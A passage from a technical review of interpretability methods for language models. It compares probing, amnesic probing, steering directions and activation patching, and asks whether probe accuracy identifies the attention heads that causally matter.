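These experiments show that a property can be readable even when the training task gives no reason to encode it. They don't show that the trained encoders ignored the property, because the researchers did not intervene on the encoders. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did intervene on BERT. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions the probe used from the model's final activations, and repeated this until no new linear probe did better than always guessing the most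 common label. They then measured how well BERT could still predict words. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

The table gives results for a setting in which BERT's input included the words it had to predict. Without any deletion, BERT predicted about 94% of them correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions deleted | Words right after deletion (%) | Words right after random deletion (%) |
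|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of readable but unused information. Probes identified them with 83–85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common label, yet deleting this information did no harm. When BERT had to predict hidden words instead, the deletion lowered its score by only 0.8 points for phrase starts and 1.5 for phrase ends.

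Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy did not correlate with a property's importance for word prediction ($p = 0.87$). This conclusion is less secure because the damage increases exactly in line with the number of directions deleted, so it partly reflects the size of the deletion. The rank correlation between probe accuracy and total damage is about −0.09, but it rises to about 0.6 after subtracting the damage from random deletion. Six properties are too few to establish either correlation. Grammatical relations are especially hard to judge because deleting any 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations leaves very little.

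### Whether the deletion was clean

Amnesic probing assumes that the directions a probe finds belong to the property being probed. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that this assumption can fail even in ideal conditions. Suppose an activation has one feature for a person's gender and another for their profession, and a probe could predict gender perfectly from the first. If profession is correlated with gender among the people closest to the probe's boundary, giving some weight to profession moves those people further from the boundary. A probe trained to maximise this distance will therefore use both features, and deleting the direction it finds will also damage the information about profession.

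Kumar and colleagues tested this by training classifiers that did not use a given concept, then applying the same deletion procedure to remove it. Deletion should not have affected accuracy, but on a language inference task, repeated deletion reduced accuracy to chance whenever the concept was correlated with the task. On two sets of tweets, accuracy fell below 60%. Someone using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the classifiers relied on the concept. Deleting random directions as a control doesn't guard against this error, because random directions have no special overlap with the features the task needs.

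The objection weakens only some of the results for BERT. Deleting a property can also remove other information, which exaggerates the property's importance, so the damage from deleting part-of-speech information may overstate how much BERT uses it. The objection doesn't explain why deleting phrase-boundary information did no damage.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, developed a way to check interventions of this kind. They score an intervention with separate probes, which they train on different data. Completeness $C$ measures how closely the new probe reading for the target property matches the intended one. Selectivity $S$, which here has a different meaning from Hewitt and Liang's, measures how little the reading for other properties changes. Reliability combines them:

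$$R = \frac{2CS}{C + S}$$

An intervention that does nothing is perfectly selective, but if the model clearly encoded the original value, the intervention has zero completeness and therefore zero reliability.

One study tested six methods of changing what BERT encodes, using sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door", where the verb must agree with "boy" and not with "keys". The methods were meant to change the encoded number of the subject without changing that of the noun nearer the verb. Every method traded completeness (how fully it changed the target property) against selectivity (how little it changed other properties), and none was reliable in all layers. Methods that replaced the property's value, for example singular with plural, were more reliable at every layer than methods that erased it. More reliable interventions also changed BERT's predictions more.

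Canby and colleagues take this as a reason to replace values instead of erasing them, not to give up on such interventions. A later paper, *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026), gives some reason for optimism. It reports a method with perfect completeness and, in nearly every test, higher reliability than three older methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M. However, these scores also come from probes. They can show that an intervention changed what is readable, but finding out whether that mattered requires checking the model's output.

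### The gap in newer models

Recent studies find the same gap in models that generate answers. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) gave eight models 80 questions whose premises contradict common sense, such as that smoking prevents lung cancer. Linear probes trained on ordinary questions recovered the answer that followed from the premises at least 96.9% of the time, while the models' yes-or-no answers were right only 35–53% of the time.

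In Qwen2.5-7B, deleting the readable direction removed 96% of the difference between the model's predictions for paired prompts with cause and effect reversed. Yet changing the activation along that direction hardly affected the accuracy of the model's yes-or-no answers. A direction's gain depends on the choice of $M$, so a model can use information for one purpose and not for another.

Ding and Zhang also patched in the whole activation from a matched question that agreed with common sense, which corrected 57% of the wrong answers. They patched at layer 27 of a 28-layer model, so the patch may simply have supplied an almost complete answer.

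*Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) tested models on sentences such as "John promised Mary to leave", where John is the one meant to leave but Mary is the nearer noun. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-0.6B answered questions about who was meant to leave correctly only 25% of the time, while a probe reached 90%. In the 14-billion-parameter version, a probe scored 100%, and the model scored 58% when it had to choose the right paraphrase. These percentages rest on only 24 sentences, and the comparison favours the probe because its score comes from the best layer and combination of tokens. Still, 25% is well below chance for a two-way choice, which suggests that a preference for the nearest noun outweighed the correct information.

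In a larger study, *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) followed the gap through training in six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, testing each at eight points. By step 1,000, linear probes could read the target variable almost perfectly in every model. But in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training stage, adding the probe's direction to the residual stream had no more effect than adding random directions of the same length. It made the answers significantly worse in four combinations from early in training and helped in one.

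The component of the activations along the probe's direction grew between 2-fold and 57-fold, so the models encoded the variable increasingly strongly without becoming responsive to this kind of push. The main test used a push of fixed length, which gets smaller relative to that component as the component grows, but Xun reports that stronger pushes also had little effect. The 12-billion-parameter model's answers improved greatly over training, so it may have been using the information along some other direction.

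### How unused information gets into a head

Some of the readable information is left over from earlier layers. Components only add to the residual stream, so whatever an early layer writes stays there unless a later one cancels it. Elazar and colleagues suggest this explanation for phrase boundaries, which BERT may use in its earlier layers and no longer need by the last. The information in the final-layer tokens in Huang and Chang's counting study may also be left over.

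A head can pick up such leftovers without any specialisation. Suppose two classes are 20 standard deviations of noise apart in LLaMA-7B's residual stream, and the noise is equally strong in all 4,096 dimensions. If a head projected the residual stream onto 128 random dimensions, it would keep on average 1/32 of the squared distance. The classes would still be about 3.5 standard deviations apart, enough for a probe accuracy of 96%. Hundreds of heads could reach that accuracy without having learned anything about the concept.

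A probe can also succeed by reading a surface feature that correlates with the label. If the false answers in a dataset tend to be longer, or to use certain words, a head that tracks length or vocabulary will appear to track truth. Word identity in ELMo's first layer and position in a chain of reasoning are other such features. The model may use the feature for another purpose, such as grammar, without using its correlation with the label.

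Redundancy can also make a head's signal unnecessary, as in the circuit where either of two signals for "round" was enough. Each of the two heads has a gain near zero while the other is active, even though removing both would break the behaviour. BERT seems to have a lot of redundancy, since deleting 264 random directions out of 768 lowered its accuracy by less than five points. A near-zero gain therefore shows that a small change to the head's output will do little by itself, but not that the head is irrelevant.

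Finally, large networks have spare capacity to carry information that a given behaviour doesn't need. In its artificial experiment, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* varied the encoder's size from 10 to 600 units. Smaller encoders did the main task equally well but retained less information about the irrelevant letter. Current language models have thousands of dimensions in which to carry such information.

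### When every location scores 100%

Probe accuracy may also fail to rank heads at all when the labels are easy to predict. Under the bell-curve model, a separation of $D = 6$ already gives 99.9% accuracy. A head with ten times that separation can score only a tenth of a percentage point higher, although switching the class could have ten times the effect on the answer. A small validation set hides even that difference, because a head with 99.9% accuracy has about a 95% chance of classifying 40 examples perfectly. This helps explain how 650 heads could tie in *RealControlBench*.

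In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, probes scored perfectly at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B because the two types of problem they had to distinguish used different vocabulary. The 250 navigation problems used words like "left" and "forward", while the 250 Boolean logic problems used words like "True" and "and".

The effects of intervention varied widely across the same layers. Deleting one direction at layer 5 lowered accuracy on navigation by 27.6 points and slightly raised it on logic. Deletion lowered accuracy by about 21 points at layers 6 and 7 and by at most 6 points at layers 0 to 4, and it had no effect at layer 20. The probes read whole layers, not individual heads, but if every head in a set had a perfect score, the scores would likewise not show which heads matter causally.

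Harder labels restore some differences in accuracy. In a second test, the researchers used only navigation problems and trained probes to predict whether the path ended ahead of or behind its starting point. At layer 5 of Chameleon-7B, accuracy was 84%, compared with 67% for always guessing the more common answer. But in eight of the ten models tested, probe accuracy was highest at the embedding layer, so it still didn't identify the layers where intervention worked. One of these models, Emu3, solved only 12–18% of the problems, although a probe predicted the endpoint's direction correctly 90% of the time.

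Ranking heads by their separation $D$ would also break ties, since $D$ has no upper limit. But $D$ doesn't include the gain either, so it would rank heads more precisely by how readable they are without reducing the uncertainty about which heads matter.

### The appeal to simple probes

Defenders of probing can reply that these problems come from probes that are too powerful. *Pareto Probing* (2020) describes it as received wisdom that probes should be simple, because a complex probe may learn the task instead of revealing what the model encodes. Hewitt and Liang's results support this, since their linear probe was much more selective than their neural-network probes, and ITI's probes are even simpler, with 128 weights each.

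The reply is right about memorisation. It also somewhat weakens the evidence from *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, which used small neural networks as probes, although changing their size made little difference in the artificial task. But even a linear probe can find information that the model doesn't use. Elazar and colleagues used linear probes to find the phrase boundaries that BERT didn't need. The probes on Chameleon-7B and Pythia were linear too, as were the classifiers in Kumar and colleagues' proof. Head A's 99.9% accuracy is the score of the best possible linear probe.

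The model's attention heads and MLPs start with linear maps, so a later one could read in a single step anything a linear probe can read. This makes linear readability more relevant than readability by a complex classifier, but it doesn't show that any later component uses the information. In LLaMA-7B, a later head maps the 4,096 numbers of the residual stream to 128 when it computes its values, so at least 3,968 independent directions have no effect on those values. Whether a later component responds to what an earlier head writes depends on the later component's trained weights, which a probe on the earlier head never uses.

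## Whether the fault lies in the chosen head or in the chosen direction

Suppose a head has a very accurate probe, but steering the head doesn't change the model's answers. The head may have no causal effect on those answers, in which case the engineer should choose another. Or the head may matter but the added vector may point in the wrong direction, and then only the vector needs to change.

The first-order formula for steering distinguishes a poor choice of head from a poor choice of direction. The gain along $v$ is $g^\top W_O v = u \cdot v$, where $u = W_O^\top g$. The vector $u$, which has 128 entries in LLaMA-7B, points in the direction in which a small push on the head's output changes the behaviour most. If $u$ is close to zero, small pushes fail in every direction. If $u$ is large but almost perpendicular to $v$, steering along $v$ fails even though the head has a strong influence.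 Such a poor direction is easy to choose by accident, since a random direction in 128 dimensions typically achieves less than a tenth of the best possible effect.

### Filters and patterns

The probe's weights and the mean difference are both natural guesses for $v$, but they can point in very different directions. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explain why in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. They distinguish between a filter, which is the set of weights that best extracts a signal from data, and a pattern, which describes how strongly the signal appears in each measurement.

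Their simplest example has two sensors, one that records a brain signal plus the heartbeat and one that records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second reading from the first, so it gives both sensors equally large weights, although the second contains no brain signal. A surgeon who used the weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

Another of their examples works equally well as a head whose output has only two numbers. The class averages are $(1.5, 0)$ and $(-1.5, 0)$, so only the first number differs between classes. The noise has the covariance matrix

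$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1.02 & -0.30 \\ -0.30 & 0.15 \end{pmatrix}$$

The negative entries mean that when noise raises the first number, it tends to lower the second. The second number therefore helps a classifier correct for noise in the first. The best weights are

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-) = \frac{1}{0.063}\begin{pmatrix} 0.15 & 0.30 \\ 0.30 & 1.02 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

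The second number gets twice the weight of the first, although it is useless on its own for telling the classes apart. Using both numbers raises the accuracy from 93% to 99%.

Suppose later layers respond only to the first number. A push of one unit along the mean difference raises it by 1, while the same push along the probe's weights raises it by only 0.45 and raises the irrelevant second number by 0.89. ITI's rescaling would widen the gap because the outputs vary less along the probe's weights. At equal $\alpha$, steering along the probe's weights would move the first number only 18% as far as steering along the mean difference.

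The mean difference isn't always the better choice. If later layers also correct for the noise, using the same weights as the probe, then $u$ points along $w$, and a unit push along $w$ has 2.2 times the effect of a unit push along the mean difference. But it also takes the output further from its normal range, because one unit is more than three standard deviations of the noise along $w$, compared with about one standard deviation along the mean difference.

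Haufe and colleagues give a formula for converting a filter into its pattern, $a \propto \Sigma_x w$, where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance of the data pooled over both classes. In the example, the formula gives $(2.67, 0)$, which points along the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, show that the pattern of the best linear discriminant is always proportional to the mean difference. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) objects to adding probe weights to activations on similar grounds. Because a probe is an operation on activations rather than an activation itself, its weights belong to a different ("dual") space, and the paper proposes adding them in that space.

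This also complicates ITI's ranking of heads by probe accuracy. A probe can be accurate even when a head's class averages differ only slightly, if it can cancel most of the noise. ITI then discards the probe's weights and steers along the mean difference, so the ranking and the steering depend on different properties of the head.

### ITI's own comparison of directions

In 2023, Li and colleagues compared directions in LLaMA-7B while keeping the method of choosing heads the same. They searched for the best strength for each direction separately.

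| Direction | Best $\alpha$ | True × informative (%) | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 30.5 | 2.16 |
| Random | 20 | 31.2 | 2.19 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 5 | 33.4 | 2.21 |
| Probe weights | 15 | 34.8 | 2.21 |
| Mean difference | 20 | 42.3 | 2.41 |

Contrast-consistent search finds a direction from pairs of true and false answers without using labels that mark which answer is true. Li and colleagues used labels only to decide which way to shift activations along that direction.

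Shifting the chosen heads along the probe's weights gained 4.3 points, while shifting the same heads along the mean difference gained 11.8, so the heads were evidently not the problem. Someone who had tried only the probe's weights might have concluded that these heads hardly mattered, since 4.3 points is less than the standard deviation of about 5 points between runs. Part of the mean difference's advantage may come from pushing the model harder, because it also changed predictions on ordinary text more, but Li and colleagues report that the mean difference tolerated stronger pushes better.

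A single direction may also miss some of the information in a head. In the head with the most accurate probe, Li and colleagues trained a second probe with weights perpendicular to the first's, and it still did better than chance. Their comparison varies only the direction, while COMPASS includes random-head and random-direction controls.

### Between the probe and the mean difference

Sadeghi and Becker made a more controlled comparison in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They tested a family of directions

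$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

where $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within the classes and $I$ is the identity matrix. A small $\lambda$ gives a direction that cancels noise aggressively, as a probe does. As $\lambda$ grows, the direction approaches the mean difference. They compared all the directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount, so no direction could win simply by disturbing the model more.

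For both truthfulness and sentiment, in all three models, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for classifying was. The same was true in 59 of 60 combinations of model, concept and layer. The best classifiers scored 0.96–0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the mean difference scored only 0.60–0.89. Yet on truthfulness, a direction close to the best classifier had only 21–64% of the mean difference's steering effect.

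The results for sentiment were less clear. Steering with the best classifier's direction worked about as well as steering with the mean difference, and a direction between the two was 27–56% more effective. However, the probing and steering texts differed. When Sadeghi and Becker matched them, the intermediate direction lost its advantage in two of the three models.

Most of these results can be explained if a push changes behaviour only through its component along the mean difference. The directions at the probe end had a cosine similarity of 0.25–0.46 with the mean difference, and pushes along them could be only 1.3–1.5 times as strong before reaching the limit on side effects. This account correctly predicted which part of the family would steer best in all six combinations of model and concept. The study measured changes in the model's preference between answers, not whether its answers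 changed.

### When the prompt is at fault

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, identify a cause of failure that lies in neither the location nor the direction. They write the first-order effect of a push $v$ on the probability of tokens that express a concept as a product:

$$\sigma_p(Jv)\;\cdot\;\sigma_p(r_c)\;\cdot\;\mathrm{Corr}_p(r_c,\, Jv)$$

The matrix $J$ turns a small change in the activation into changes in the logits. The vector $r_c$ has a 1 for every token that expresses the concept and a 0 for every other token. The standard deviations and the correlation weight each token by its current probability $p$.

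The first factor, capacity, measures how much the push changes the model's output. The second, responsiveness, is small when the concept's tokens are either very unlikely in the current context or already almost certain. The third, alignment, measures whether the push favours those tokens over others. In tests on four models and 50 concepts, low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%, while low alignment could make the push suppress the concept.

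For a single head, low capacity in every direction would mean that the model doesn't use the head's output. Low capacity or alignment along one particular $v$ would mean that the engineer chose the wrong direction. Low responsiveness would be a fault of the test prompt. For example, steering is unlikely to make "round" the next word if the prompt asks for a soup recipe, but that is little evidence about the head. Shafran and Geva found that, as long as the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the probability that steering added went to tokens that were already among the most likely 2.5% before steering.

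They also found that mean-difference directions had 26% more capacity than probe weights. They then trained new probes at the same layers, with weights restricted to high-capacity directions. Median steering performance improved by 17–118%, depending on the model, while accuracy at detecting the concept fell by only 3%. This is strong evidence that many failures of probe-based steering come from the chosen direction, since the layers stayed the same and accuracy barely changed. However, the high-capacity directions vary between texts, so one fixed vector may not suit every prompt.

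### What a probe weights and what the model uses

In Gemma-2-9B, Tiwari and colleagues found that few of the features most aligned with a truth direction were also among those the answer was most sensitive to. Ablating these shared features flipped far more answers than ablating features aligned only with the direction. The direction as a whole did matter, since deleting it flipped 18% of answers, but ablating just 16 of the shared features flipped 12%. Ablating the 16 features most aligned with the direction changed the probe's output more than three times as much as ablating the shared ones, but flipped half as many answers.

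Selecting features by sensitivity alone worked no better. Ablating the 16 features with the largest gradients flipped only 5% of answers. A large gradient means changing a feature would affect the answer, but ablation can only remove activity that is present, and some of these features may have been almost inactive. Attribution patching avoids this problem by multiplying the gradient by the size of the change in activity.

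Tiwari and colleagues found their truth direction by predicting activations from labels, the reverse of what a probe does. Haufe and colleagues would call this direction a pattern rather than a filter, which may help explain why deleting it had an effect. Tiwari and colleagues decided against a logistic-regression probe because its most heavily weighted features depended on how strongly large weights were penalized. With a strong penalty, the probe still classified at least 98% of its training examples correctly, but its top 30 features barely overlapped with those of a probe trained without a penalty. Many different directions can therefore classify equally well, and high accuracy doesn't show which of them the model uses.

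A direction may affect the answer without controlling the intended behaviour. In these tests, the model was told to answer deceptively, and 16 shared features influenced whether it said "True" but not whether it was honest. Ablating them changed 86 of 800 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

Xun's Pythia study tested the filter itself by using the weights of logistic-regression probes as steering vectors. These vectors rarely had more effect than random directions. In the fully trained 12-billion-parameter model, the basic push was about half as large as the activation's typical component along the probe's direction, but it changed the gap between the right answer's logit and the next highest by only about 0.002.

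This result is compatible with a fault in either the head or the direction, because each test used one location and one kind of edit. That edit added the probe's weight vector, and Xun did not try the mean difference. The measurements were also less sensitive in larger models. The largest effect in the study was 0.016, below the noise level of about 0.03 in the two largest models. A replication in two OLMo-2 models gave similar but weaker results.

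Both studies, like the comparison by Sadeghi and Becker, edited the residual stream rather than the outputs of single heads. The gap between filters and patterns could be smaller in heads. ITI had over 4,700 training examples to fit 128 weights, whereas Sadeghi and Becker had fewer examples than dimensions, which makes a probe's direction much less certain. But ITI's comparison used head outputs, and the gap was still large.

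### The predict/control discrepancy

Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), who had both worked on ITI, named this problem the "predict/control discrepancy" in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*. The term covers cases where the best vector for predicting a model's behaviour differs from the best one for steering it. They accept that a probe may just be picking up irrelevant correlations, but they also suggest a cause specific to transformers.

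Suppose a layer adds information about the previous token to the current one, so that the activation $t_i$ becomes $t_i + A\,t_{i-1}$ for some matrix $A$. If a direction $v$ marks a toxic token, the layer's output has two directions for toxicity, $v$ for the current token and $Av$ for the previous one. Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates echo features. A probe trained at the end of the prompt, where the last token is often a harmless word such as "the", may learn only $Av$. But the toxicity of the next word may depend more on $v$, so subtracting $Av$ would do little. The most effective edit would probably combine the two, in proportions that can only be found by experiment.

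They describe this as speculative, but it is a natural concern for attention heads because heads copy information between tokens and ITI trains its probes on the last token.

*Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) tested how well several methods could make four models write about a chosen topic. For simple topics, methods that took their directions from the model's output matrix generally worked better than probes. Bhalla and colleagues think probes and steering vectors had learned spurious correlations. All the methods tended to make the text less coherent, and asking for the topic in the prompt worked better.

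Switching to the mean difference won't always fix the problem. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that mean-difference steering works when a concept's direction lines up with the model's output matrix. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, steering raised the probability of the target answer by 0.77 for continents, which lined up well, but the change was typically below 0.01 for concepts that did not, such as odd and even numbers.

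### Patching only the part a probe reads

Combining probing with patching can help show whether the fault lies in the head or the direction. The researcher patches only the activation's component along the probe's weights, using the value from a second run of the model. That value determines the size of the change, so the researcher doesn't have to tune an intervention strength. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) call this probe-aligned patching in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*.

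Wong and colleagues used it to study how Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B answer questions with four options. They used a probe on the activation at the line break after each option to predict whether that option was correct. They then swapped either the letters or the texts of the options and patched activations from the original prompt into the altered one. The table shows how much of the original answer's lost logit each patch restored, where 1 is full recovery. These patches matched options by letter.

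| Model and change | Probe component only | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, letters moved | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Llama, texts moved | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Qwen, letters moved | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Qwen, texts moved | 0.38 | 0.91 |

In Llama, a single direction accounted for most of the effect. When the option texts had moved, patching that direction worked much better than patching the whole activation, probably because the whole activation also included details of an option that no longer matched its surroundings. When Wong and colleagues matched options by text instead of letter, patching the probe component had little effect or made things worse.

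A four-way probe could identify the winning option right after the model had processed the last option, but patching the probe's directions at that point had a negligible effect. Patching them just before the answer had a large effect.

Wong and colleagues warn that a failed patch may only mean that one direction is too few. A patch may also fail because filters differ from patterns. In the two-number example, the class averages differ by $(3, 0)$, but patching one average into the other along the probe's weights changes the output by only $(0.6, 1.2)$. The first number moves a fifth of the way, so the patch could fail even if the answer depended entirely on that number. Moving the output along the mean difference until the probe's reading matches that of the other average would change it by the full $(3, 0)$.

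To test a single head, a researcher could first patch its whole output. If the model's answer doesn't change, the head is the more likely fault, although other heads may be supplying the same signal. If the answer changes but patching only the component along the probe direction has no effect, the direction is the more likely fault, and the mean difference is the obvious direction to try next. If both patches work but steering still fails, the problem may be the steering strength or the choice of prompts. A successful patch along one direction calls for some caution because it can work through a route the model doesn't normally use. Wong and colleagues patched only the residual stream and left attention heads to future work.

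## Whether the two methods select the same heads

If heads with accurate probes usually had large causal effects, probing and patching would put roughly the same heads at the top, and the choice between them would matter little. The most direct check would be to score every head in a model by probe accuracy and by patching effect, then report the rank correlation. No study appears to have published that number. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* comes closest. It reports a near-zero correlation, but only among highly ranked heads, and leaving out the weak ones can hide a relationship that holds across the whole model.

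A rank correlation over all heads would also be hard to interpret. *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka et al., 2026) compared exact patching with attribution patching on the 5,120 heads of Llama-3.1-70B. Both methods estimate the same effects, and they agreed on 19 of the top 20 heads, yet their rank correlation over all heads was only 0.60. Most heads have effects close to zero, so their order is probably little more than noise. The number of heads that the two top lists share is more useful for choosing heads.

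Causal rankings can be stable enough to compare with correlational ones. In a model with 144 heads, *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.974 between ablation effects on two separate sets of prompts. If a causal list and a correlational list share few heads, sampling noise in the causal scores is not necessarily the reason.

### Causal heads and concept heads

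Opiełka and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of this kind, using two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They chose seven concepts, each a relation between words: antonyms, synonyms, categories, cause and effect, translation, past tense and plurals. Each concept appeared in three formats: open-ended examples in English, open-ended examples in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English. They used 50 prompts for each combination of concept and format, or 1,050 in all.

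They ranked the heads once by patching, averaging the effects over all concepts and formats. For the second ranking they used representational similarity analysis (RSA), a technique from neuroscience, which scores a head in four steps:

1. Run the model on every prompt and record the head's output.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between the outputs for every pair of prompts, about 550,000 pairs.
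3. Mark each pair with a 1 if the two prompts illustrate the same concept and a 0 if they don't, whatever their formats.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the similarities and the marks.

A head scores highly if its outputs for antonym prompts are similar across English, French and multiple-choice versions, and differ from its outputs for plural prompts. We call the heads at the top of this ranking "concept heads" and those at the top of the patching ranking "causal heads".

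Like probing, RSA is correlational and requires no intervention. Unlike a probe, which is a classifier that can pick out one informative direction and ignore the rest, RSA fits no weights and compares whole outputs. Suppose a head's output has two numbers, one that is 10 or −10 depending on the format and one that is 1 or −1 depending on the concept. A probe can recover the concept perfectly from the second number. But the cosine similarity is −0.98 for two prompts with the same concept in different formats, and 0.98 for two prompts with different concepts in the same format. If all four kinds of pair are equally common, the head's RSA score is about 0.45, compared with 1 for a head that carries only the concept.

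The causal heads seem to represent concepts in a way that depends partly on the prompt format. Three heads in Llama 3.1 70B were among the ten with the largest patching effects in every format. Their outputs clustered by concept within multiple-choice prompts, but outputs for the same concept in open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly perpendicular. A probe trained on a single format might therefore be accurate on these heads even though they don't score highly on RSA. Opiełka and colleagues compared heads' causal effects with how consistently they represent a concept across formats, so their results may understate the overlap between the heads selected by causal effect and those selected by ordinary probes.

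### The overlap expected by chance

Two lists of $K$ heads from the same model will share some heads even if the rankings are unrelated. In a model with $N$ heads, each head on the first list has a probability of $K/N$ of being on the second, so the expected overlap is

$$E = K \cdot \frac{K}{N} = \frac{K^2}{N}$$

The table compares this with the overlap that Opiełka and colleagues found.

| Model | Heads | Shared in top 20 | Chance | Shared in top 100 | Chance |
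|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 1 | 0.4 | 28 | 9.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,120 | 0 | 0.1 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 784 | 4 | 0.5 | 39 | 12.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 5,120 | 1 | 0.1 | 13 | 2.0 |

The two methods select mostly different heads. Their top-five lists have no head in common in any model, and their top-100 lists share between 6 and 39 heads. But the rankings aren't independent. The top-100 overlap is about three times what would be expected by chance in three models and nearly seven times in the fourth. Even the smallest overlap, six heads in Llama 3.1 70B, would occur only about 1.3% of the time if the lists were unrelated.

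Much of this excess may arise because both kinds of head occur in similar layers, as Opiełka and colleagues found. The chance calculation treats every head in the model as equally likely to make either list. If both lists came from the same third of the layers, the expected overlap would triple, which is enough to account for three of the four models. This would explain the result for Qwen 2.5 72B only if both lists came from the same 15% or so of the layers.

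Scores designed to capture causal influence also disagree with each other, so a small overlap doesn't show that a correlational score is at fault. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) compares single-head patching with a score based on what heads contribute to the output's logits. The two methods' top ten heads had two in common in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B, compared with about 0.1 expected by chance. Ablating the heads with the highest logit scores as a group seriously damaged performance, although some of them had little effect when patched one at a time. A head's absence from a patching list is therefore weak evidence that the head doesn't matter.

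Ties in probe accuracy can reduce the overlap further. Suppose the 20 heads with the largest patching effects were all among the 650 that tied for first place in *RealControlBench*, from which ITI picked 48. The two lists would share only about 1.5 heads on average ($20 \times 48 / 650$), even though every causal head had a perfect probe. Milder versions of this problem are likely wherever probe accuracy is spread over hundreds of heads, as in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, while patching effects are concentrated in a few.

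### Steering with each set of heads

Opiełka and colleagues then steered the models with both kinds of head. For each concept and format, they added up the average outputs of the top heads and inserted the total into the residual stream. Steering worked best with one to five heads, depending on the model. At those sizes, the two steering vectors were built from entirely different heads.

The test prompts mixed two tasks. A typical prompt contained three pairs of English antonyms, then two English-to-French translations, then a new word. The models tended to translate the word, and steering was meant to make them give its antonym instead. The steering vectors came either from English open-ended prompts, which matched the test format, or from one of the other two formats.

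Llama 3.1 70B originally gave "sweet" a 2% probability for the word "salty". The table shows which tokens gained the most probability, in percentage points.

| Format the vector came from | Causal heads | Concept heads |
|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| French, open-ended | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| English, multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

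The vector from the causal heads worked best when the formats matched. When it came from French prompts, it produced the beginnings of French antonyms, and when it came from multiple-choice prompts, it produced the bracket that precedes an answer's letter. The vector from the concept heads promoted "sweet" every time. Across concepts and models, the causal heads had larger effects in the original format, while the concept heads had smaller effects that varied less between formats.

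The concept heads matter under steering even though patching ranked them low, but they had little effect when the prompt contained no examples of the task. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that these heads can strengthen a task already present in the prompt but cannot introduce one. Patching measures something closer to the ability to introduce a task, because it starts from prompts whose examples no longer show the relation.

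Patching still missed the top concept heads when it moved outputs between prompts of different formats instead of the same format. Opiełka and colleagues tested all six combinations of different formats in Llama 3.1 70B. The top five heads from patching always included between one and four of the original five causal heads, and never one of the top five concept heads. Patches into multiple-choice prompts had very small effects, so those two combinations are weaker evidence than the others.

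The RSA ranking also favoured heads that represent all seven concepts at once. Opiełka and colleagues acknowledge that it could miss heads that specialise in one concept, and such heads might overlap more with the causal ones.

### Removing heads that represent a pattern

Pinier and colleagues ablated concept heads to test whether models need them. They used 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, which had to continue word sequences with patterns such as AAABAAA, where each letter stands for a word. They gave each head three scores: a patching score, an RSA score for how consistently it represented the abstract pattern, and a "brain score" for how closely its outputs resembled human EEG recordings from the same task.

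They then removed increasing numbers of heads in the order of each ranking and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing the same number of random heads. The difference peaked at 42.6 percentage points for the patching ranking, with 12.5% of heads removed; at 20.7 points for the RSA ranking, with 19.5% removed; and at 12.8 points for the brain score ranking, with 24.5% removed. In all 17 models, removing heads by RSA score lowered accuracy more than removing random heads did.

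Ablating concept heads therefore does have an effect, but they are a much weaker guide than causal heads to which heads the model depends on. These peaks also involve far more heads than people normally steer. The random sets had the same number of heads as the ranked sets but were not matched by layer, so part of the concept heads' apparent importance may come from their position in the model.

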